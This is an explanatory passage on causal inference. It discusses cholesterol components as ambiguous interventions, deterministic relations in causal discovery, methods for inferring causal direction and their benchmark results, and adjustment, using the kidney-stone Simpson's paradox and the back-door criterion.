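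A large trial has cast doubt on the idea that HDL protects the heart. In the dal-OUTCOMES trial, which Gregory Schwartz and colleagues reported in 2012, 15,871 people who had recently been in hospital with a heart attack or unstable angina took either the drug dalcetrapib or a placebo. HDL rose by 31–40% with the drug and by 4–11% with the placebo, while LDL hardly changed. About 8% of each group later died of coronary disease or had a heart attack, a stroke or another event that the trial counted. HDL may therefore be more a sign of good health than a cause of it. Alternatively, the drug may have had a harmful effect that offset a benefit, or "HDL" may be ambiguous too, since HDL particles vary and different drugs may change different ones.

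The evidence about LDL is more consistent. *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (Berzuini and Bernardinelli, 2026) compares changes to two drug targets, HMGCR (the target of statins) and PCSK9. Changes to either target are associated with similar reductions in coronary disease per unit of LDL reduction, as one would expect if lower LDL were responsible. But both targets also affect the receptor that removes LDL from the blood, so the benefit could come from this shared pathway. The pathway is also uncertain for side effects, since the associations with diabetes could come from lower LDL, from cells taking up more LDL through the receptor, or from weight gain.

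### Pearl's defence of do(obesity)

Epidemiologists have had a similar argument about obesity. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman objected that studies of obesity and death don't specify which interventions on body mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height) they are comparing. Diet and exercise might bring the same person to the same BMI but lead to different risks of death. If so, "the effect of obesity on mortality" is not well defined.

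Pearl (2015), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that do(obesity) refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention, which changes only obesity and the things it affects. Exercise may also strengthen the heart directly, but that is a side effect of exercise, not part of the effect of obesity. Pearl points out that people can't change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or amount, yet they still talk about how tyre pressure affects a ride.

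He also argues that the effect of obesity alone is useful to know. If each unit of obesity shortened life by 20 years, it would be worth looking for a weight-loss drug, even one with side effects. If each unit shortened life by a tenth of a year, the search would be a waste of money.

This is a good reply when the problem is side effects, which violate Woodward's second condition. But no intervention can change total cholesterol and leave LDL, HDL and the other parts as they were. Pearl imagines "Lady Nature" carrying out the intervention on obesity, but even she would have to choose which part to raise in order to raise total cholesterol. Applying do(x) mechanically to the diagram LDL → total ← HDL would delete both arrows and leave the risk of heart disease at 48%, but the total would then no longer be the sum of its parts, which is impossible.

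BMI is more like total cholesterol than tyre pressure, because extra weight may be fat or muscle. Pearl partly concedes this when he assumes people can agree on "the vector of measurements that characterizes Obesity". Detailed measurements, such as the amount of fat and where the body stores it, would remove much of the ambiguity, but the intervention would then be on those measurements, not BMI. Hernán and Taubman therefore seem to be right about BMI, although Pearl seems to be right about well-chosen variables.

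### Choosing the variables

It isn't always obvious which variables are the underlying ones. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes imagines two particles on a line whose positions, p and q, are independent. The variables c = 2p + q and d = p + 2q describe the same system. If p is 2 and q is 3, then c is 7 and d is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second in place changes c to 3 and d to 6, so an intervention on one variable in the first description is an intervention on two in the second. Likewise, changing c alone requires moving both particles. To lower c from 7 to 4 while keeping d at 8, the first particle must move to 0 and the second to 4.

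If p and q vary equally, c and d have a correlation of 0.8. Neither c nor d causes the other, and Spirtes argues that they have no hidden common cause either, because p and q don't cause c and d. The two pairs describe the same facts in different terms. Variables can therefore also be correlated because they overlap in what they describe.

For the particles, p and q are the more natural choice because they belong to separate places. Spirtes doubts that this reasoning carries over to biology or psychology, where the properties of interest usually occupy the same place. A drug might well change total cholesterol without changing the difference between LDL and HDL. The total and the difference would then be the convenient variables.

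Another defect of the total is that we can't recover LDL and HDL from their sum, whereas we can recover p and q from c and d together.

### What the data can show about a total

Spirtes and Scheines also ask what researchers could learn if they measured the total without knowing that it has parts. They add two diseases to the example. High HDL raises the probability of disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9, and high LDL raises the probability of disease 2 from 0.3 to 0.8.

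The two diseases are independent of each other, and each is correlated with the total. An algorithm using the reasoning that identified sneezing as the common effect of colds and hay fever would put arrowheads at the total and conclude that it causes neither disease. But raising the total through HDL would greatly increase disease 1. If ambiguous interventions are possible, the algorithm must therefore return "can't tell" instead of "no effect".

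Some conclusions about the effects of total cholesterol still hold. Suppose the probability of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when the total is low, medium or high, regardless of which part is high. In this case, Spirtes and Scheines call the effect of the total on heart disease determinate, because every way of setting the total gives the same result. Its effect on disease 1 is still indeterminate. The independences now match those in the sneezing example, with the total in place of sneezing and heart disease in place of nose-wiping. Researchers can correctly infer that P(heart disease | do(total)) equals P(heart disease | total), even if they don't know about LDL.

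With the original figures, the data show that total cholesterol leaves out information about heart disease. Among people with a medium total, about 36% of those with disease 1 have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without disease 1. Disease 1 is a sign of high HDL, which the total alone doesn't reveal. Researchers would notice this problem only if they had measured something that responds more to one part of the total than to the other.

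### How exact relations defeat stability

A determinate effect, which is a variable fixed exactly by its causes, violates stability. An example is the chain X → Y → Z, where X is the pair of LDL and HDL levels and Y is total cholesterol, an exact function of X. Z is heart disease, with the probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8.

Once total cholesterol (Y) is known, also knowing LDL and HDL (X) does not help predict heart disease (Z), as the Markov condition requires. Adding the total to LDL and HDL does not improve the prediction either, because people with the same levels of both have the same total. Y is therefore independent of Z given X, even though there is an arrow from Y to Z. This independence does not come from influences cancelling, and changing the three probabilities would not remove it.

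The inductive causation algorithm would therefore delete the link between Y and Z because of X, and the link between X and Z because of Y. Heart disease would have no links, even though it is eight times as likely when total cholesterol is high as when it is low.

Exact relations can also produce accidental independences. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, by Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), includes an example with the sum and the difference of two independent, normally distributed variables. The covariance of the sum and the difference is the variance of the first variable minus the variance of the second. If the variances are equal, the covariance is zero, and the sum and the difference are independent even though they share both causes. A slight change in either variance would make them dependent.

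If the function from X to Y is one-to-one, the data are even less informative. Suppose a yeast incubator has a dial with three settings, for 20, 25 and 30 °C, and the dial also controls a fan. The yeast grows faster at higher settings, perhaps because of the warmth, the moving air or both. The dial setting and the temperature predict each other with certainty, so any data that fit the hypothesis that temperature affects growth fit equally well the hypothesis that the dial affects growth in another way, such as through the fan.

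Setting the temperature separately would show whether the warmth or the fan speeds up growth. An experimenter could turn the dial to its highest position and use ice packs to keep the incubator at 20 °C. If growth stayed slow, the warmth would be responsible, and if growth sped up, the fan would be. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) states more generally that a variable's direct causes can replace it in any conditional probability if they determine it exactly. Only an intervention on the variable itself, which breaks its tie to those causes, can show its role.

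When Y is defined from X, no experiment can change Y while holding X fixed. Nobody can change the sum of LDL and HDL while holding both fixed, just as nobody can change a temperature in Fahrenheit without changing it in Celsius. Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same quantity, so there is nothing to test. The reverse experiment is possible for cholesterol, because LDL and HDL can change while their sum stays the same. Someone could raise LDL by ten units, lower HDL by ten and see whether heart disease changes. This would test whether the total is all that matters for heart disease.

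### An average that no diagram can represent

One might hope that a cleverer diagram would represent all the independences. Garrabrant and colleagues use an average to show that this is impossible. Let X be a list of numbers, Y their average, and Z the average plus some independent noise. If the numbers are LDL and HDL, then Y is half their sum, and Z could be the reading from an imprecise test that responds only to the sum. Three facts hold:

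- given Y, the list X is independent of Z, because Z depends on the list only through its average;
- given X, the average Y is independent of Z, because the list fixes the average;
- Z is not independent of X and Y taken together.

If some diagram implied the two independences and no others that would contradict the third fact, it would contain an unblocked path from Z to Y or to a member of X. If the path reaches Y first, no member of X lies on the stretch between Z and Y, so holding X fixed can't block that stretch, which contradicts the second fact. If the path reaches a member of X first, holding Y fixed can't block the stretch up to that member, which contradicts the first fact. Stability therefore fails whatever the true diagram is.

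The contradiction depends on the relation being exact. Verma and Pearl (1988), in *Causal Networks*, note that when every combination of values has positive probability, independences in data follow the same rule as separations in a diagram. An exact average rules out most combinations, since two readings of 4 and 8 can't have an average of 5. A tiny rounding error would restore the rule in principle, but in practice the dependence between Y and Z given X would then be far too weak to detect, which is the same problem that near-violations cause.

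### D-separation and factored spaces

One repair is to keep the diagram and change how we read it. D-separation, with a capital D, keeps the two ways of blocking a path in d-separation and adds a third. In *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989) define a path as also blocked if the variables held fixed determine the value of any variable on it. In the chain X → Y → Z, holding X fixed determines Y, so it blocks the path from Y to Z.

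Garrabrant and colleagues state that D-separation does not cover this case, but the 1989 definition seems to cover it if a path's endpoints count as part of the path. Pearl and his co-authors also report a proof that D-separation finds every independence that follows from the diagram and from knowing which variables are determined by their direct causes.

The diagram marks which variables are fixed exactly by others, but it doesn't specify the functions. If LDL and HDL were the only parts of total cholesterol, the total and HDL would fix LDL by subtraction, so LDL would be independent of heart disease given the other two. D-separation misses this independence because it works out values only from causes to effects. It also can't discover exact relations, because someone must mark them on the diagram beforehand.

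The factored space models of Garrabrant and colleagues replace the diagram with a set of independent factors, like separate dice rolls, and treat every variable as a function of those factors. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Holding something fixed can make factors dependent on each other, so the history must then also include any factors that have become dependent on those already in it. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap.

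For the average, three factors are enough, one each for LDL, HDL and the error of the test:

| What is held fixed | History of LDL and HDL | History of the average | History of the test reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Factors 1 and 2 | Factors 1 and 2 | Factors 1, 2 and 3 |
| LDL and HDL | Empty | Empty | Factor 3 |
| The average | Factors 1 and 2 | Empty | Factor 3 |

With nothing held fixed, the histories overlap, so the test reading depends on LDL, HDL and their average. In the second row, the average is constant and shares no factor with the reading. In the third row, a lower LDL must come with a higher HDL, so the first two factors are tied together, but neither affects the reading any longer. All three facts about the average follow. The independence that D-separation missed also follows, because LDL has an empty history when the total and HDL are held fixed.

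Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent under every choice of probabilities for the factors. This generalises the corresponding theorem for d-separation to variables that are functions of one another. The theory covers only finite sets of possibilities, so a normally distributed variable has to be divided into steps first. The theory also leaves the effect of the total ambiguous, because changing either of the first two factors changes the total. Two variables with a one-to-one relation always have the same history, so the incubator's dial and temperature remain indistinguishable.

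### Finding exact relations in data

Researchers who don't know the structure need algorithms that can handle exact relations. The simplest remedy is to leave variables out. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that the most principled response may be to split the analysis into parts, none of which contains variables that determine one another. Analyzing LDL, HDL and heart disease without the total would avoid the problem with the chain. But this works only if researchers have measured LDL and HDL separately, which they had not done in the early studies of cholesterol.

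Other algorithms check for exact relations as they run. One sign of such a relation is that the conditional entropy of Y given X is zero, meaning that no uncertainty about Y remains once X is known. The algorithm can then avoid deleting a link between Y and Z merely because they are independent given X. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021) review several such methods in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*. They find that most of the work doesn't establish which diagrams the methods can recover, and that the methods don't allow for hidden common causes.

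Sometimes running the tests in the right order avoids the problem. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, consider records of river flow from different catchments. A catchment's label fixes its altitude exactly, so holding the label constant would make altitude look irrelevant to the flow. Their method therefore tests altitude first, and then tests whether the label gives any further information about the flow. If it does, that suggests an unmeasured difference between catchments.

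Another option is to score whole diagrams. Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, found that an exact search for the best-scoring diagram can handle exact relations under fairly mild assumptions. This makes sense because a diagram that leaves heart disease without any links would fit the data badly and score poorly, even if tests had seemed to justify deleting those links. However, an exact search can take a lot of computation, because the number of possible diagrams grows extremely fast with the number of variables.

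None of these methods can distinguish between models that make identical predictions. Suppose that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and that the risk of heart disease rises by 0.3 points for each unit of the total. Then the risk also rises by 0.3 points for each unit of LDL or HDL. A model with one arrow from the total and a model with an arrow from each part fit every possible dataset equally well, including data from experiments. A doctor choosing a treatment does not need to choose between the models, because they predict the same result for any change in LDL or HDL.

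## Altitude and temperature: direction from the shape of a relation

Mountain weather stations are usually colder than stations at sea level. Lifting a thermometer with a balloon would lower its reading, while heating or cooling a station would not change its altitude, so altitude influences temperature and not the reverse. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) uses records from 349 German stations to address the harder question of whether someone who saw only the two unlabelled columns of numbers could work out which was the cause.

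Independence tests can't distinguish x → y from y → x, because the two diagrams are equivalent. Some methods instead assume that causal mechanisms take a certain form, and check which direction fits. Most of them also assume no hidden common causes, feedback or selection. Even the German data don't quite meet these conditions, because the country's mountains are in the south, so latitude is connected with both altitude and temperature. But being further south should make the high stations warmer, and they are colder, so altitude must have the stronger effect.

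### Additive noise

In an additive-noise model, y = f(x) + noise. The function f can have almost any shape, but the noise must be independent of x, meaning that its distribution is the same at every value of x.

Suppose x is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance, and y is x plus either 0 or 1, again with equal chance. The possible combinations are:

| y | Probability of y | Possible values of x |
|---|---|---|
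| 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3 |

In the forward model, the noise is 0 or 1 with equal chance whatever x is. A backward model would need the form x = g(y) + noise, with the noise independent of y. But when y is 0, x can only be 0, so the noise has one possible value, and when y is 1, x can be 0 or 1, so the noise has two. No choice of g changes this, because g(y) shifts the possible noise values at each y without changing how many there are. An additive-noise model therefore fits x → y but not y → x.

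This argument depends on the noise being additive. In a reverse mechanism, a coin toss could decide between the two values of x when y is 1, 2 or 3, and have no effect when y is 0 or 4. This would produce exactly the same table. Mooij and colleagues show that such a mechanism can be constructed for any two continuous variables with a positive density, so without some restriction on the mechanism, the data never favour either direction. They call the additive-noise principle an empirical assumption and a special case of Occam's razor. If y were the cause, an additive model from x to y would fit only when the distribution of y happened to suit the mechanism that produces x.

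With real data, an analyst fits a curve that predicts temperature from altitude, subtracts the predictions from the actual temperatures, and measures how strongly the differences, called residuals, depend on altitude. The analyst then repeats the procedure with the variables swapped and chooses the direction with the weaker dependence. Mooij and colleagues proved that a version of this method finds the right direction, given enough data, if an additive-noise model holds in exactly one direction.

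Addition makes little sense for categories such as blood groups. For these, *Entropic Causal Inference* (Compton, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) chooses the direction that needs less randomness to reproduce the data. Its guarantee applies to variables with very many categories. The rule gives a tie in the small example above, because one coin toss is enough in either direction.

### Straight lines and normal noise

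A curved relation is usually enough to reveal the direction, even with normal noise. With a straight line, the result depends on the noise. Take y = 0.6x + noise, where x has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.64, as in model A from the section on proteins. The best straight-line prediction of x from y is 0.6y, which leaves the residual

x − 0.6y = 0.64x − 0.6 × noise.

Both y and this residual contain x and the noise. Their covariance is 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.6 × 0.64 = 0, so they are uncorrelated whatever the distributions. If x and the noise are both normal, y and the residual are also independent, so the direction cannot be determined from the data, as with models A and B.

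The direction can still be identified in every other case. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two weighted sums of the same independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both sums is normal. If x or the noise isn't normal, the residual still depends on y. Correlation can't detect this dependence, but a more general test can. The example with 0, 1, 2 and 3 is of this kind, since its relation is a straight line.

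The linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM), which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, uses this fact to find whole diagrams. In Ni's chain x → y → w, conditional independences could not distinguish an effect of 0.4 from no effect. If the noise in all three variables is non-normal, LiNGAM finds both arrows and therefore the effect.

The method assumes straight-line relations and no hidden common causes, and measurement error can also make its results wrong. If the noise is only slightly non-normal, a limited sample provides little information about causal direction. This problem may be common, since the sum of many small influences tends towards a normal distribution.

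Data from more than one setting can help show the causal direction even when the noise is exactly normal. Suppose that x has a variance of 4 in a second country, but the mechanism behind y is the same. The slope for predicting y from x is still 0.6, while the slope for predicting x from y rises from 0.6 to 1.15, so only x → y has a stable mechanism. Montagna (2025) proved in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* that two extra datasets with sufficiently different amounts of noise are generally enough to identify a diagram of any size, even if the relations are curved. The proof assumes normal noise, no hidden common causes and mechanisms that stay the same across the datasets.

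### Relations without noise

If x determines y exactly and each value of y comes from only one value of x, an additive-noise model fits in both directions with zero noise. Independence tests also fail on exact relations, as the total cholesterol example showed. In 2010, Povilas Daniušis and colleagues proposed information-geometric causal inference (IGCI) for this case. The method compares the function with the distribution of the supposed cause.

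Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let y = x². Then 10% of the values of x are below 0.1, so 10% of the values of y are below 0.01. Only 0.5% of the values of y are in the equally wide interval from 0.99 to 1. The density of y is 1/(2√y), which is greatest near zero, where the curve y = x² is flattest.

If x is the cause, this is easy to explain, because the flat part of the curve squeezes many values of x into a narrow range of y. If y is the cause, the function is x = √y, and its slope is also 1/(2√y). The values of y would then be densest where the function is steepest, by exactly the amount needed to make x uniform, and the assumption that y causes x gives no reason for this match.

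IGCI assumes that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism carry no information about each other, in the sense that the density of the cause is uncorrelated with the logarithm of the function's slope. For an increasing function between two variables scaled to run from 0 to 1, this implies that x is the cause if the average of log f′(x) over the values of x is negative. Here f′(x) = 2x, and the average is log 2 − 1, or about −0.31. The same calculation for the reverse direction gives +0.31. In effect, the rule labels the more evenly spread variable as the cause.

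The assumption is plausible for altitude and temperature because the weather service decides where to put its stations, while atmospheric physics determines how temperature changes with height. But if the service had chosen sites that covered the range of temperatures evenly, and the relation were curved, temperature would be more evenly spread than altitude, and IGCI would give the wrong direction, from temperature to altitude. The same error is possible whenever people or evolution have adjusted a mechanism's inputs to produce particular outputs.

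IGCI also can't find a direction if the relation is a straight line, because the slope is then the same everywhere. Its answer can depend on how "evenly spread" is defined, since one version compares each variable with a uniform distribution and another compares it with a normal one. Mooij and colleagues give no general rule for choosing between them.

### A hundred real pairs

To test such methods, Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables from 37 datasets. They chose pairs whose direction seemed clear from what the variables mean, such as the age and length of a sea snail, or the cement content and strength of concrete. Pairs from the same dataset share a single weight, because they are not independent tests. The collection, often called the Tübingen pairs, has since grown to 108. According to *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025),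 it is the only widely accepted real-world dataset for this problem.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The original additive-noise method was right 63 ± 10% of the time, and a variant reached 69 ± 10%. On simulated data, methods of the same type scored up to 85%. The results on real pairs are encouraging but don't establish that the methods work, especially because the researchers compared 37 methods and some were bound to do well by luck. They estimate that 65% accuracy would need about 120 independent pairs to be statistically significant, roughly three times as many as they had.

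IGCI had scored around 80% on an earlier, smaller collection but did less well on this one. When the researchers added random noise a billionth the size of each variable's standard deviation, two of the original versions did no better than chance with the uniform reference. Noise that small can't hide a real relation, but it does separate repeated values. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from rounding in the data. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) also points out that more of the causes than the effects in the collection are discrete. Age, often recorded in whole years, is the cause in many pairs, so a method could score well just by choosing the coarser variable as the cause.

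A few of the causal directions listed as correct in the collection are also debatable. For example, it lists national income per person as a cause of life expectancy, but healthier people may also earn more.

Published scores are hard to compare because researchers use different pairs and rules. *One Ruler*, a working paper (Stienstra, 2026), compares several methods and requires an answer for every pair. A method called SLOPE scored 77.2%, below its published figure of 82.4%, which left out pairs for which the method gave no answer. IGCI scored 66.1% with a uniform reference and 54.5% with a normal one.

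Stienstra's own method has no adjustable settings. It sorts each column by the other and checks which one an ordinary file compressor then shrinks more, relative to its original size. It scored 74.7% (95% confidence interval 63% to 85%), and 88% on the half of the pairs where it was most confident. But it failed a test Stienstra specified in advance. On simulated relations that were reversible and free of noise, it should have been right about half the time, but was right only 28% of the time. It must therefore be responding partly to something other than causation.

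### How simulations reveal the answer

Real pairs with known directions are scarce, so most tests use simulated data, which can make the task too easy. In the example with 0, 1, 2 and 3, the variance of x is 1.25 and that of y is 1.5. Always picking the variable with the smaller variance as the cause would give the right answer here without looking at the relation.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that this is a general problem. In typical simulations, variance tends to increase from causes to effects, because each effect inherits variation from its causes and adds noise of its own. A simple baseline that exploited this pattern performed as well as some leading algorithms. When the researchers rescaled the variables to have equal variances, those algorithms no longer found the correct diagram.

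Outside a simulation, variances depend on the choice of units. Altitude has a larger variance than temperature if we measure it in metres and a smaller one if we measure it in kilometres, so the rule would give opposite answers for the same stations. Rescaling removes this clue, but Reisach and colleagues found that the simulations also leave a pattern in the covariances, so rescaling is not a complete solution.

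### Results in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods often relax the additive-noise assumption. Klippert, Huynh and Marx (2026), in *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression*, allow the amount of noise to depend on the cause, as it would if temperatures varied more among low stations than among high ones. They compared versions of their method, LOSCAR, with seven others on 19 benchmarks, most of them simulated, after rescaling all the variables. Some of the results were:

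| Method | Average accuracy on all 19 benchmarks | Accuracy on the Tübingen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ROCHE | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| QCCD | 67.6% | 77.1% |
| LOSCAR | 90.0% | 71.7% |
| CDFM | 78.8% | 62.3% |
| FoundCause | 86.6% | 61.0% |
| SKEWD | 84.6% | 46.0% |

QCCD had the lowest average of all the methods but came second on the real pairs. SKEWD did well on average but was worse than guessing on the real pairs. Success in simulations is evidently a poor guide to success on real data.

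FoundCause and CDFM are neural networks trained on many simulated systems to recognise causal direction. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) report a better result for their model than Klippert and colleagues did, with 78 of 102 pairs right, or 68.4% after weighting. Klippert and colleagues used 99 pairs and the model's default settings, whereas Blöbaum and colleagues averaged ten runs, which may explain part of the difference. In Blöbaum and colleagues' tests, one version of LiNGAM got 50 of the 102 pairs right, no better than guessing. Results for additive-noise tests also depend on the details of the test, and two versions in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) scored 54.1% and 66.3%.

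The best methods are therefore right on roughly 70–77% of real pairs. That is probably better than chance and may improve on the 63–69% of the earlier additive-noise methods, but the uncertainty is too large to be sure. Researchers have also had years to adjust their methods to the same small collection of pairs. For a single pair such as altitude and temperature, these methods provide weak evidence, and ordinary knowledge of what the variables mean is a much better guide.

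### Causal chambers

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two computer-controlled devices that produce real data. They can set some of the physical variables in each device and measure others. They know how the devices work and have checked the devices' causal diagrams by experiment, so they don't have to rely on judgement to decide which variables affect which.

One device is a tunnel in which the settings of a light source and polarisers affect the readings of several sensors. Klippert and colleagues ran their methods on 10,000 observations of 20 variables from this tunnel, with no targeted interventions, and counted how many of the 39 true arrows pointed against the order each method found. A random order would get about 20 wrong. LOSCAR got 12 wrong and LiNGAM 25. HOST, which assumes normal noise, got all 39 wrong, possibly because the variables at the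 start of the causal chains were close to uniform.

FoundCause got none wrong and CDFM got only one wrong. Klippert and colleagues caution that the comparison may be unfair, because the process that generates the tunnel's data is public and developers could have trained their models on similar systems. A network might also have learned that uniformly distributed variables tend to be causes, which would work in the tunnel but not necessarily elsewhere. On the T-cell data, the older kinds of method did better than both networks, although the reference diagram for those data is in doubt.

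## Kidney stone treatments: computing an effect by adjustment

The causal directions in kidney stone treatment are in little doubt. The size of the stone influences which treatment the doctor chooses, and both size and treatment influence the result. The diagram doesn't show how much the choice of treatment affects the result.

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, studied 1,052 patients. Of these, 350 had open surgery and 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a form of keyhole surgery. The researchers counted a treatment as successful if, three months later, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. Keyhole surgery cost about half as much and succeeded more often. Bottou (2018), in *Confounding*, divides the results by the size of the stones:

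| Stones | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Open surgery did better with small stones and with large ones, but worse overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, Karl Pearson had already described it in 1899 and George Yule in 1903.

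Doctors tried to avoid open surgery unless the stones were large, so 77% of patients with large stones had it, compared with 24% of those with small ones. Large stones are harder to treat by either method. This means that most of the easy cases were treated with keyhole surgery.

### Deleting the factor for treatment

Let z be the size of the stones, x the treatment and y the result. The diagram has arrows from z to x, from z to y and from x to y, so the joint probability is

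P(z, x, y) = P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z).

The middle factor describes how doctors choose treatments. If a hospital gave every patient the same treatment, this factor would no longer apply, just as the factor for the barometer reading dropped out when somebody pushed the needle. Deleting it and adding up the results for small and large stones gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over z.

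Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones. The probabilities of success are therefore

- open surgery: 0.51 × 0.931 + 0.49 × 0.730 = 0.833;
- keyhole surgery: 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.688 = 0.779.

This calculation is called adjustment. The raw success rates are also weighted averages, but their weights are P(z | x), the mix of stones among patients who had each treatment. Small stones have a weight of 25% in the raw rate for open surgery and 77% in the raw rate for keyhole surgery. Adjustment gives them a weight of 51% in both. As Bottou and colleagues (2012) warn in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a hospital that switched everyone to keyhole surgery would get worse results than the raw rate suggests. Its success rate would be 77.9% instead of 82.6%.

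The effect of treatment in the whole population can't reverse in this way, because it is the average of the effects in the groups, weighted by their size (Ding 2023, *A First Course in Causal Inference*). Here open surgery raises the success rate by 6.4 percentage points for small stones and 4.3 for large ones, or 5.4 overall.

Adjustment removes the distortion due to stone size, but chance could still account for much of this difference. Only 80 patients with large stones had keyhole surgery, yet their results have a weight of 49% in the adjusted rate for that treatment. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −1 to 12 points for the 5.4-point difference.

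The product formula also works for more complicated policies. An analyst can replace P(x | z), rather than delete it, with a new rule for choosing treatments, which Spirtes calls the manipulation rule. For example, if doctors used open surgery for all large stones and keyhole surgery for all small ones, the success rate would be 0.51 × 0.867 + 0.49 × 0.730, or 80%. That is about three percentage points lower than with open surgery for everyone, but about half the patients would avoid a major operation.

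### The back-door criterion

Researchers can compute the effect of any variable in a diagram on any other if the diagram has no loops and includes every common cause of its variables, and if they have measured all the variables. They can do this because each factor left in the product after the deletion is a conditional probability that they can estimate from the data.

In fact, they need far fewer measurements. Pearl shows that it is enough to measure x, y and the direct causes of x, and then adjust for those direct causes. If some of them are hard to measure, other variables may do instead. Pearl's back-door criterion says that a set of variables is sufficient for adjustment if:

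1. no variable in the set is an effect of x, direct or indirect;
2. the set blocks every back-door path from x to y, meaning every path that has an arrow pointing into x.

Back-door paths create correlations between x and y that don't come from x's effect on y. If we block all of them without disturbing the paths from x to y, the only correlation left is due to that effect. The kidney diagram has one back-door path, treatment ← size → success, and holding size fixed blocks it.

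The criterion is most useful when intuition fails. Suppose that wealthier patients see a doctor sooner, so their stones are smaller, and that they also have more say in their treatment. Suppose too that a metabolic disorder makes stones larger and treatment less successful. There is now another back-door path:

treatment ← wealth → size ← disorder → success.

Size is a common effect on this path, so adjusting for size alone opens it. But not adjusting for size would leave the original back-door path open. Adjusting for size together with either wealth or the disorder closes both paths, so researchers who have measured wealth don't need to know who has the disorder.

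Adjustment also requires both treatments to occur in every group, a condition called positivity. If every patient with large stones had received open surgery, the data would contain no success rate for keyhole surgery on large stones. That rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate for keyhole surgery could be anything from 44% to 93%. A larger sample of the same kind would not narrow this range.

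### Adjusting for the wrong variables

Researchers often adjust for every variable they have. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) complains that most standard textbooks warn about leaving out relevant variables but don't explain which ones are relevant. Readers of those textbooks may conclude that more adjustment is always better.

One mistake is to hold fixed a variable on the path from cause to effect. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, so the diagram is drug → pressure → stroke. The drug reduces the share of patients with high pressure from 60% to 20%. Strokes occur in 10% of patients with high pressure and 2% of the others, so the drug reduces the risk of stroke from 6.8% to 3.6%. But among patients with the same pressure, the drug makes no difference, so an analyst who adjusted for pressure would conclude that it doesn't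 prevent strokes.

Adjusting for such a variable can be reasonable if we want to know something other than the total effect. Ding reproduces figures on graduate admissions at Berkeley, which Peter Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975. Together, the six largest departments admitted about 45% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. Within departments, most of the gap disappeared, and one department admitted 82% of the women and 62% of the men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If gender influences the choice of department, adjusting for department removes part of the total effect of gender on admission. That is appropriate if we are asking whether departments treated male and female applicants differently. But the answer could still be wrong if an unmeasured variable influenced both the choice of department and admission, because department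 would then be a common effect of gender and that variable.

Epidemiologists encountered this problem in the birth-weight paradox. Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to die than other babies, but among babies with a low birth weight, they are less likely to die. It would be a mistake to conclude that smoking protects small babies. Cinelli and colleagues give a plausible explanation with the diagram

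smoking → birth weight ← birth defects → death.

A small baby whose mother doesn't smoke must be small for some other reason, such as a birth defect or malnutrition, and that reason may be more dangerous than smoking. Holding birth weight fixed therefore makes smoking look safer than it is.

Adjusting only for variables that precede the treatment doesn't always prevent this error. In the diagram x ← u → z ← v → y, z may come before x, but it is a common effect of u and v. If x also affects y, the raw comparison gives the correct effect, and adjusting for z biases it. This bias is called M-bias, after the shape of the diagram. Gorbach and colleagues construct an example in which the true effect is 16 percentage points in size but adjustment shrinks the estimate to 6. They describe the example as extreme and cite simulations suggesting that M-bias is often small in practice.

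Adjustment can also increase an existing error. Suppose x has no effect on y, but a hidden variable u affects both. Let x = z + u and y = u, where z and u are independent and have equal variances. In the raw data, y rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of x. Among cases with the same z, all the variation in x comes from u, so y rises by 1 for each unit of x, which is double the error in the raw data. But adjusting for a variable that affects only y doesn't introduce an error and can make the estimate more precise.

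### The same table with one arrow reversed

The same kidney table could have come from a different study, in which doctors chose the treatment by tossing a coin. Each treatment started with its own course of drugs, which could shrink the stones, and doctors recorded stone size only after the drugs had worked. The numbers are the same, but the arrow now runs from treatment to size.

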